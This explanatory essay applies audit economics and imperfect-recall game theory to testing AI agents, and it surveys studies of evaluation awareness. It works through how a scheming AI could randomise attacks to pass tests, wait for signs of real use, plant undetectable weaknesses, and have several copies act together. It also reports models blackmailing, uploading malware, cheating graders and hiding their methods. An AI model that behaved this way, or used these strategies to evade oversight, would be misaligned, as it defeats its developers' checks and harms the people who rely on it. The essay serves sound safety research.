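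The threat of an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages. Raising *a* from 4% to 100% therefore saved less than a third of the money that would otherwise have gone missing. Olken suggests this was partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom proof of a crime. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some corruption may have shifted from theft to nepotism.

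In Brazil, a smaller increase in audit risk greatly reduced corruption in purchasing but didn't change the quality of health services or compliance with the rules for cash payments to poor families. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment run with the federal audit agency, which told the mayors of 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. That raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

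The deterrence threshold helps explain this. If every audit led to punishment, raising the audit risk from 5% to 25% would only change the behaviour of people whose possible loss was between 3 and 19 times their gain. People with more to lose would already be honest, and people with less would carry on cheating. Zamboni and Litschig give a similar explanation. Purchasing officials can go to prison, and their paperwork can prove their guilt. Health workers risk at most their jobs, and can easily dispute a complaint that a clinic was closed. Families receiving cash payments mostly obeyed the rules already, perhaps because neighbours and local officials can see how many children they have and roughly what they earn. Zamboni and Litschig couldn't rule out that corruption moved to spending outside the federal audits, or to later years.

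### An AI that runs as many copies

The formula for catching at least one of *n* acts applies to AIs as well as people, because it doesn't depend on what the offender knows or believes. If an AI runs as many copies, *n* is the total number of harmful acts by all of them. Even if each copy acts only once, with a 0.5% risk of being caught, 139 acts give the company an even chance of catching at least one, which would allow it to withdraw every copy.

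Drivers and vendors adapted because they remembered earlier checks or heard about them. A coding agent that starts each task with no memory of the last can't remember earlier checks, but it can still find review comments in the company's files or notes left by other copies. Developers may also train later versions on work that auditors have marked. The company can block some of these routes by keeping audit records where the agent can't read them. More frequent audits then needn't teach the agent how to avoid them, whereas more frequent visits may have taught vendors in Chile to do so.

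Duflo and colleagues point out that at the start of a crackdown, before drivers have learned where the police are, police catch the most people by concentrating on the most popular road. If an agent can't learn where the auditors look, the company could likewise concentrate its audits on the changes where sabotage is most likely. But a capable agent may work out, without any experience, that a sensible company would do this, so some random audits elsewhere are still worthwhile.

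The effect of past audits doesn't carry over to an agent without memory. By contrast, the number of drunk drivers in India took about 91 days to return to its earlier level after the checks ended. To keep each new copy of the agent cautious, the company would have to mention the audits in every task. This is easy, but the agent may not believe it. Olken's villages received a first round of real audits partly to show that the threat was serious, but a copy without memory wouldn't remember such a round.

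People also respond more gradually than copies would. Drivers differ in how much they want to drink and how much they fear the police, so a slightly higher risk deters a few more of them. Copies of one model in the same situation stand to gain and lose the same amounts, and their judgement is much the same. Raising *ad* from 9% to 11% might therefore stop nearly all of them or make no difference, and the company doesn't know where the threshold is. A trial that finds no effect from a small increase in audits is weak evidence about what a larger increase would do.

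Copies can also act at the same time, which weakens deterrence. Suppose *L* = 9*G* and *ad* = 20%, which is twice the threshold for a single act. One copy acting alone would lose *G* on average. Now suppose eleven copies act before the auditors review any of their work, each copy keeps its gain unless the auditors catch it, and the AI loses 9*G* in total from the company's response, however many copies the auditors catch. Together the copies gain 8.8*G* on average and lose about 8.2*G*, so the attack is worthwhile.

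The copies could do this without communicating. If each one expects the others to reason as it does, it can treat its own decision as a decision for all of them. The company can reduce the risk by limiting how many sensitive changes go live before the auditors finish with earlier ones.

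## What happens when an AI cannot tell a test from real use?

An agent with imperfect recall can't remember its earlier moves, so it may not know how often it has already acted. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of a driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and is worth 0 to him, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he exits with probability *x* each time, he gets home with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and reaches the motel with probability (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. His average payoff is highest at *x* = 1/3, where it is 4/3.

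The driver randomises because he wants to act differently at the two exits but must use the same rule at both. He has no opponent to surprise. A scheming AI is in a similar position if it meets the same situation first as a test and later in real use. It would like to behave well in the test and attack in real use, but it can't tell which is which.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this problem doesn't require memory loss, since a driver might remember every exit clearly and still be unable to work out which one he has reached. They also found that a driver who recalculates at an exit may want to abandon his original plan, and called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that a careful analysis removes the inconsistency. The results below assume that the AI keeps to the plan that looked best in advance.

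### A thousand tests and ten thousand real uses

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant. A company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, so it runs 1,000 tests. If it never catches the assistant planting a vulnerability, the company uses it 10,000 times, which would be two days' work for the coding agent at the software company.

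A scheming AI can choose how often it plants vulnerabilities. If it recognises every test, it can pass all 1,000 and then plant a vulnerability in all 10,000 real uses. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars that switched to a low-emissions mode during official tests. A pass then gives the company no evidence about the AI's intentions, and the chance that it is misaligned stays at 50%. A simple argument for safety overlooks this because it assumes that a misaligned AI plants vulnerabilities at a fixed rate, such as 1% of tasks. Under that assumption, the AI would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a pass would be very strong evidence of good intentions.

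Now suppose tests and real use look exactly the same. The AI has to choose one probability *q* of planting a vulnerability, which applies to every task. Kovařík and colleagues start with an AI that gains 1 from each vulnerability in real use and is indifferent between complying and not being deployed, so both are worth 0. It passes the tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>1,000</sup> and then plants 10,000*q* vulnerabilities on average, so it wants to maximise

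10,000*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>1,000</sup>.

A higher *q* means more vulnerabilities if the company deploys the AI, but a lower chance of deployment. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *q* = 1,000*q*, so the AI's best choice is *q* = 1/1,001. The AI then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, and plants about ten vulnerabilities if deployed. A pass lowers the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to 27%. This is useful evidence, but far weaker than the simple argument implied.

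Extra tests mainly make the AI attack less often in real use. With 10,000 tests, its best *q* falls to 1/10,001 and it plants about one vulnerability instead of ten, but it still passes about 37% of the time.

The 37% also depends on the AI being exactly indifferent to honest work. The next table uses the general formula of Kovařík and colleagues to show what happens when the AI slightly likes or dislikes it. A value of −0.01, for example, means that 100 honest tasks would cancel the AI's gain from one vulnerability.

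| Value to the AI of complying once in real use | Best *q* | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Vulnerabilities if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | almost zero | 5,005 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The more an AI dislikes honest work, the less likely it is to pass, and at −0.01 it will almost certainly fail. An AI that gets slightly more from honest work than from staying on the shelf never attacks, so it passes every test and does no harm as long as it can't tell tests from real use. The company can't infer the AI's goals from a perfect record. If the AI later learns to recognise real use, its behaviour could change completely.

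These figures also assume that the AI wants as many vulnerabilities as possible. Some attacks, such as copying the customer database, need to succeed only once. An AI planning such an attack does best by attempting it on only about one task in 4,200. It then has a 79% chance of passing the tests and, once deployed, a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, so its overall chance of success is about 72%. To reduce that to 3.5%, the company would need 100,000 tests, ten times the number of real uses.

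Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, extend this kind of model to several types of task. They point out that an AI may behave well on one type because it hopes to attack on another. Suppose an agent gains ten times as much from a flaw in the login code as from a flaw elsewhere, and login tasks make up half of both the tests and real use. Its best plan is to leave the other code alone and attack on 2 in 1,001 login tasks. It still passes 37% of the time and plants ten flaws if deployed, but all ten are now in the login code. The company can limit the AI's expected gain by testing each type of task in proportion to its frequency in real use multiplied by the value to the AI of an attack on it.

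### Screening and disciplining

Testing can help a company by revealing a misaligned AI before deployment, or by making the AI behave better once deployed. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these effects screening and disciplining, and work out which one the company should aim for. In their model, the AI takes either a good or a bad action on a single real task. The company can run tests that look identical to the real task, but it can't punish the AI or restrict its choices.

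| Outcome | Payoff to the company | Payoff to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, takes the good action | *G* | −1 |
| Deployed, takes the bad action | −1 | *R* |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

Here *G* is the company's gain from good work relative to the harm from bad work, whereas in the audit formula it was the AI's gain. *R* is the misaligned AI's gain from the bad action relative to what it loses by taking the good one. An aligned AI wants what the company wants and always takes the good action.

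If a misaligned AI takes the good action with probability *s*, deploying it is worth *sG* − (1 − *s*) to the company, which is positive when *s* is above 1/(*G* + 1). Deployment is worth (1 − *s*)*R* − *s* to the AI, which is positive when *s* is below *R*/(*R* + 1). Both can gain only if *RG* > 1. Otherwise, the company can never profit from a misaligned AI, and the best it can do is screen it out.

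Consider a company for which a bad change does ten times as much damage as a good change is worth, so that *G* = 0.1, and an AI with *R* = 4. The company would need the AI to behave well at least 91% of the time, but the AI would rather not be deployed than behave well more than 80% of the time. The company should therefore screen, and it can do so by deploying only an AI that passes every test. With *N* tests, the misaligned AI's best probability of good behaviour is

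*s* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

More tests make the AI more careful, but *s* never rises above 80%, so the AI is very unlikely to pass a long run of tests. It passes a single test 40% of the time, all of ten tests 4% of the time and all of 20 tests 0.4% of the time. The indifferent AI in the model of Kovařík and colleagues has no such ceiling, so it can still pass them all 37% of the time, however many tests there are.

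Disciplining becomes possible when bad work does less harm. If *G* = 1 and *R* = 4, the company gains from any AI that behaves well more than half the time. It can announce that it will run many tests and deploy any AI that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly under 80%. A misaligned AI will then behave well almost exactly that often, and the company will nearly always deploy it. On average, the company gains 0.6 from a misaligned AI and 1 from an aligned one. If the two are equally likely, its average gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it could identify and reject every misaligned AI.

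That trade-off is reasonable for ordinary carelessness, but few companies would accept an AI that sabotages one task in five. If a flaw in the login code does 1,000 times as much harm as a good change does good, disciplining can be worthwhile only when *R* is above 1,000.

The two strategies also differ in how much commitment they need. Screening needs none if there are enough tests. A single failure proves that the AI is misaligned, so the company no longer wants to deploy it and has no reason to break its own rule. To discipline an AI, the company has to be willing to reject one that is worth using. Suppose a misaligned AI behaves well 75% of the time and misses the cutoff of nearly 80%. With *G* = 1, the company would still gain by deploying it, and an AI that expects the company to give in has no reason to behave well.

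Without commitment, the company can earn at most 0.5 on average in this example, the same as it would with perfect screening, and it needs only two tests to do so. It deploys the AI if it passes both tests, and one time in five if it passes the first and fails the second. A misaligned AI then behaves well half the time, so the company breaks even on average when it deploys one, and all of the company's profit comes from aligned AIs.

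### When the AI remembers its tests

Imperfect recall is easiest to arrange for an AI that starts each task afresh, because the company can run many copies from the same starting point. An agent that keeps notes or works on one project for weeks may know exactly how many tests it has taken. Chen and colleagues show that the company can still create uncertainty by randomising the number of tests.

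Suppose the company picks a number from 0 to 99 at random, each equally likely, and runs that many tests before the real task. It rejects the AI at the first bad action. On its first task, the AI knows that it has taken no tests but doesn't know whether any are coming. Every task is equally likely to be the real one, so waiting doesn't improve its odds, and each time it behaves well it risks missing its only real opportunity. Its best plan is to attack immediately. The company catches it unless the number picked was zero, so the AI succeeds 1% of the time.

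The company can also get good behaviour from an AI that remembers earlier tasks, by making each task more likely than the last to be real use. With *R* = 4, it can raise the probability by 25% from each task to the next. The AI then behaves well on every task except the last possible one. In a long enough series, the real task is in that final position about 20% of the time, so the AI behaves well in real use about 80% of the time, the same rate as under imperfect recall.

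But the company has to follow the draw, even when the draw is zero. It must then deploy an untested AI, knowing that a misaligned one would attack immediately. Unless it was already fairly confident in the AI, it would prefer to run a test first. The arms inspector has the same problem sticking to announced odds, but the company has more at stake because it must sometimes take a risk it knows is bad.

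If the company can't commit, testing fails. On the last possible task, the AI knows that it can't be in a test, so it will attack if it is misaligned. A misaligned AI could behave well until then, so good behaviour on earlier tasks doesn't make the company any more confident. A company that wasn't willing to deploy the AI before testing therefore won't deploy it for the last task either. That makes the task before it the last possible real one, and the same reasoning applies again. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, a company testing an AI with perfect recall can do no better than decide based on its initial opinion of the AI. If *G* = 1 and half of AIs are misaligned, the company's average gain is 0, compared with 0.5 under imperfect recall.

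A company that wants to test an agent with a long memory therefore needs a way to bind itself, such as having an outside body make the random draw and control the release.

### Signs that give the setting away

Tests rarely match real use exactly. Kovařík and colleagues, using a result from Chen and colleagues, consider an AI that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that it is in a test or in real use. It always complies when it knows it is in a test and always attacks when it knows it is in real use. When it sees no sign, its behaviour depends on whether signs are more common in tests or in real use.

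If real tasks often contain signs that they are real, a task without one is more likely to be a test. The AI can then comply on every unmarked task and attack only when it sees a sign, so the company never catches it. If only tests contain signs of what they are, an unmarked task is more likely to be real, and the AI will never get a better opportunity. To attack at all, it has to attack on some unmarked tasks, and some of those will be tests.

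The next table gives the chance that a misaligned AI with *R* = 4 fails at least one test, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formula.

| Number of tests | No signs | Signs in 30% of real uses only | Signs in 90% of tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 10% |
| 5 | 87% | 22% | 41% |
| 10 | 96% | 0% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0% | 95% |

In the third column, extra tests make the company less likely to catch the AI. Each one makes it riskier for the AI to attack without a sign, while attacking after a sign remains safe. With seven or more tests, the AI attacks only after a sign, so it passes every test and, if deployed, attacks in 30% of cases. With signs in 90% of tests, the company wastes most of its tests, but it can compensate by running more.

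The more the AI dislikes honest work, the more common signs must be before it stops taking risks. With *R* = 4, more tests eventually expose the AI if fewer than 20% of real uses have a sign. If the AI is instead indifferent between complying and not being deployed, and faces 1,000 unmarked tests, it waits for a sign as long as at least one real use in 1,001 has one. At that rate it would still plant about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, the same as without signs, but its chance of reaching deployment would rise from 37% to 100%. Running 10,000 tests instead would not change what the AI does.

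The company can recover much of what it has lost if every sign that occurs in real use also appears in some tests. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will then expose a misaligned AI, however informative the signs are on average, as long as no sign becomes so rare in tests that seeing it effectively proves that the AI is in real use. A misaligned AI gains nothing from deployment unless it attacks after at least one kind of sign, and the company will eventually produce that sign in a test.

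The number of tests needed can be large. Suppose a certain sign appears in 90% of real uses and only 1% of tests. An AI with *R* = 4 passes 100 such tests 37% of the time, 1,000 tests 4% of the time and 2,000 tests 0.4% of the time. Without such signs, 20 tests would be as effective as these 2,000.

Even when an AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, tests can miss harms triggered by conditions that are rare in testing but common in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone in a snowy region. As with rare harms in random audits, testers need 1/*ε* tests on average to meet a condition that appears in a share *ε* of them. Suppose a condition that triggers harm appears in one test in 10,000 but in every real use. Testers who run 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance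 of never seeing it. Srivastava's bound implies that no method of estimating from those tests how often harm will occur in real use can guarantee an average error below about 23 percentage points.

A schemer could choose a trigger that testers can't reproduce. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there can be triggers no feasible amount of testing would reveal. For instance, an AI might wait for a message with a valid digital signature from an outside organisation, which the company cannot forge. Hiding such a trigger from the AI in real use would be more practical than trying to include it in tests.

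### Does the AI care only about real outcomes?

Both models assume that the AI gains nothing by misbehaving in a test. Current AI systems often misbehave in situations they describe as tests. In the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that the repository was real.

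It is hard to know how far to trust such statements. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic showed pieces of evidence from one of the incidents to separate copies of the model involved, which correctly identified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had identified only 1% of them that way in its reasoning. When researchers changed the transcript to leave no doubt that the systems were real, the model judged it a little more likely that it could cause real harm, but carried on.

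An AI that attacks whether or not the situation is real is easier to catch than either model predicts, because it doesn't hold back in tests. But if an AI behaves well in real use and is willing to attack simulated targets, making tests more realistic could cause harm, because the AI might mistake a real system for a simulated one and attack it. The uncertainty that restrains a schemer may therefore make such an AI more dangerous. The company could reduce that risk by training its agent to treat every target as real, even in tests, unless it has permission to attack.

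### Does the company recognise harm when it happens?

Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, pretending, to their model. The AI does something that serves its own aims but that the company can't distinguish from good work. For example, it might write a subtle weakness into its work that no reviewer would recognise. A misaligned AI then never truly complies, because pretending is just as safe as complying and worth more to it.

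Even weak forms of pretending can defeat the tests. Suppose an undetectable weakness is worth only 1% as much to the AI as an obvious vulnerability. The AI can plant one in every task, pass all 1,000 tests and then plant 10,000 more in real use, which are worth as much to it as 100 obvious vulnerabilities. If it could only comply or plant obvious vulnerabilities, its best plan would get an average of only 3.7 of them into real use, given the risk of failing the tests.

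The AI can attack more often if reviewers miss some of its attacks. If they recognise only a tenth of the obvious vulnerabilities, the best *q* for the indifferent AI rises tenfold, to about 1%. It still passes 37% of the time, but when it does, it plants about 100 vulnerabilities instead of ten. The pass rate stays the same, so the company can't tell from it that the reviewers have become worse at recognising attacks.

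One way to deal with undetectable harm is to limit how much of it the AI can do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) applies this approach to an AI that advises a human decision-maker. A misaligned adviser can distort its report, but the human will detect the distortion if the report contradicts what they already know. The human can therefore limit the possible damage by choosing what information and how much discretion to give the AI. Similarly, the software company could let the agent change only a few lines of login code at a time, leaving less room for a hidden weakness.

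An honest AI can fail tests by mistake. If it accidentally introduces a vulnerability in one task out of 1,000, it too will pass 1,000 tests only about 37% of the time. If the company can't tell an accident from sabotage, the honest AI and the indifferent schemer have almost identical records, and a pass is no evidence of good intentions. If the company allowed a few failures, more honest AIs would pass, but the schemer could also attack more often. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic AI may favour attacks that look like honest mistakes.

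Chen and colleagues accept that their method suits only some tasks. The company must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result accurately, and the task must have consequences only in real use. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but long projects that require planning are harder to check and simulate, and they may also be the most valuable work an AI can do.

### Does one failure really bar deployment?

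Developers do release models that have misbehaved in tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it believed another model was about to replace it. Anthropic still released the model. Anthropic also says that, in its reports on earlier models, it had described milder forms of the recklessness behind the 2026 incidents.

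Deploying an AI after it fails a test can be reasonable, since the developer may judge that the test was artificial or that safeguards will prevent the same behaviour in use. But in these models, an AI that expects the developer to deploy it after a failure has less reason to behave well, either in tests or afterwards.

Companies also use test results to decide how much freedom to give a model, not just whether to accept it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who commits in advance to rules linking test results to permissions. In the paper's model, an AI can hide abilities it has but can't fake ones it lacks.

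When an AI cannot tell a test from real use, whether testing helps depends on how ability relates to alignment. If more capable AIs are also better aligned, the designer can give more freedom to those that show more ability. A capable AI has no reason to hide its skill and a weak one can't imitate it, so the designer does as well as if it knew each AI's abilities and aims. If more capable AIs are worse aligned, the designer would like to restrict them more, but they can underperform to get the looser rules meant for weaker AIs. Bergemann and colleagues find that testing is then futile, and that the designer should offer every AI the same set of permissions.

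A company may also retrain an AI that fails a test and then test it again. If retraining leaves the AI's aims unchanged and each version has a 37% chance of passing, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first five versions passes. Redrawing until a draft passes has the same weakness. The true chance may be higher or lower, because the AI may change its behaviour if it expects another attempt. Chen and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI may be less disciplined if it thinks a successor with similar aims could be deployed later, since it would then lose less by failing a test.

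## Can tests be made to look like real use, and do models act on the difference?

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that people had with an older model.

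### Replaying real conversations

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked an older model three questions about a spreadsheet. Researchers pick one of the user's messages at random, say the third, delete everything after it, and have a new model write the next reply. The new model sees three real questions and two real answers. This is resampling with a different model, and researchers do it to learn how that model behaves before anyone relies on it.

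An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers weren't already tracking. For each kind they do track, a grading model measures the share of replies that contain it, and the researchers use that share as their forecast for real use. If OpenAI releases the new model, they run the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The software company could do something similar before upgrading its coding agent by giving the new version a sample of last month's requests.

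To test whether a model can recognise a replay, Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Two monitors searched the model's written reasoning, one for statements that its alignment was being tested and the other for any reasoning about oversight. The table compares real use and replays with two groups of traditional tests, one for scheming and one for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score).

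| Measure | Real use | Replays | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy called it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning stated that it was an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning dealt with oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

On four tests of ability in areas such as coding and mathematics, the detector's figure was also between 98.9% and 100%. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

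If half of a model's tasks were traditional tests and half were real, a verdict of "test" from this detector would be right about 95% of the time. If replays replaced the traditional tests, that verdict would be right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A verdict of "real use" is just as useful to a schemer. The detector labelled only about one in 10,000 of the scheming tests as real use, so an AI that misbehaved only after that verdict would have behaved well in nearly all of them.

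A schemer might still be able to recognise a replay. The detector had to choose between real use and a test, and a replayed conversation is genuine up to its last reply, but a schemer could look for signs of replaying instead. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this comparison, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers. It may notice that those answers don't sound like its own.

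### How good were the forecasts?

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, such as lying about tool use, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

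The replays were most useful when behaviour changed. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual prompts for this purpose, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly seven times. But across all 20 kinds of disallowed content, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 weren't measurably better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

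The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The rate forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 5,000 tasks a day, that would mean nearly two cases a day instead of one every 12 days.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the software generating the replays differed from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed.

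An accidental difference in the environment therefore hid about 95% of one kind of misbehaviour, with no sign that the model was holding back on purpose. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this sort of problem an evaluation-deployment mismatch. A model may mistake a test for real use and still act differently in deployment because the test doesn't model deployment accurately.

Outside evaluators can't see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell outsiders roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common, at least in chat.

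### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay than chat because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on the state of the files and servers at that moment. If an unreleased model ran those commands on live systems, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate what each tool command would have returned. They worked with about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI. The simulator had up to four aids: it could read the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from the time of the run, look up past commands and their results, and consult network services without changing anything.

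In a test of how realistic the simulations were, GPT-5.4 saw the start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is impressive for ordinary work, but it may not hold for sabotage. The original run helps the simulator only while the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent tries to open a password store that the old one never touched, the simulator may have to invent the response. The simulation is therefore likely to be least convincing when an agent starts to misbehave, and an average over typical runs would barely show this.

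### Why rare, high-stakes situations are hardest to imitate

A sample of past conversations contains only situations that have already happened, in roughly their original proportions. In OpenAI's experiments, the method couldn't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in one million simulated conversations.

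The software company has less data than OpenAI. It would have to replay about three million old tasks, or 600 days' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful act that occurs once in a million tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for random audits.

The company could replay more of the tasks where it expects trouble, such as changes to the login code, and then adjust its estimate to account for oversampling them. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method. Replaying past tasks won't help with situations that have no precedent. If the company plans to let the new agent approve its own changes, its records contain no task in which an agent had that power, and a scheming agent may wait for that power before misbehaving.

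Some tests have to be written by hand, and it is hard to make a very valuable opportunity to misbehave believable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios where an agent might act against the organisation it works for. The models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. A company can copy its file system exactly, but it will struggle to explain why one of the files contains unprotected credentials for all its systems.

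Real incidents provide better material for tests. After an unreleased model for long tasks misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI turned the failures it observed into tests. It found that improvement on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. AISI's replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack in July 2026 also started from a real incident. But such tests cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has already noticed.

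OpenAI presents simulation as an addition to hand-made tests and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists all three among the company's current methods, along with monitoring during training and use.

### Does believing in a test change what a model does?

If models behaved the same way whether or not they recognised a test, recognition would do little harm. But then traps and tests would not deter them.

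*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tasks were long, and in each one an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

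Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. For instance, an agent that meets a restriction might think the test measures its ability to finish the job, and so look for a way around the restriction.

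A small experiment by peralice, also from November 2026, seems at first to contradict this. peralice took the trap in which Claude Fable 5.2 had cheated in 34% of runs and added one line to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The model then cheated in 7% of runs. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

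The two results may be compatible. The added line announced a test and also stated that the test measured behaviour, so an agent has good reason to think that cheating will count against it.

A company that tested Fable 5.2 in this trap only with the line in place would underestimate how often the model cheats without it by a factor of nearly five. Even the 34% cheating rate without the line may be a poor guide to real use, because the model could have suspected a trap anyway.

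The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single trap. Because the runs are expensive, it used only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The line was also far more blatant than anything a model would normally see. The post's original title described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

Fable 5.2 cheated on a public coding test that had exploitable flaws but wasn't a trap. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 across peralice's own benchmark, but peralice judges that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally. Fable 5.2's improvement may therefore be largely confined to traps it can recognise.

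*WARP* found a similar effect in browser agents, which operate a web browser on a user's behalf. It tested six models on benchmarks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. On one benchmark, telling the agent explicitly that the task was a test lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral statement of the same length didn't. An agent that knows it is in such a test may more easily guess that the hidden instructions are a trick.

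### What the model thinks the test is for

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse if it thinks the test measures ability. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of prompts used in safety testing. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

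Researchers at Google DeepMind found much the same with Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. When Gemini took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, it acted unethically more often. In one case it reasoned that the solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a different kind of misconduct, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web research test and used that knowledge to get at the answers.

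In another study, OpenAI used invented documents to give a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these roles. One test required the agent to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

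So an agent will be deterred only if it thinks that a task may be a test and expects sabotage to count against it in that test. The software company could state in every task that its reviewers look for weakened security checks and treat them as failures. That should help with an agent that is merely fixed on completing its task. In Ghosh's experiments, too, a plain instruction not to cheat did more to reduce cheating than a notice about monitoring.

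But a schemer would learn from the same statement what the reviewers look for. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 that expected a check on their methods and responded largely by trying to hide what they had done.

None of these experiments varied how likely a model thought it was to be caught, although doing so would test deterrence more directly. Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-4 playing a stock trader tempted to use inside information, but GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models. To find out whether one fake opportunity in ten would deter its agent, the software company will have to tell some copies of the agent those odds, tell others different odds, and compare how they behave.

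### Awareness that a model doesn't put into words

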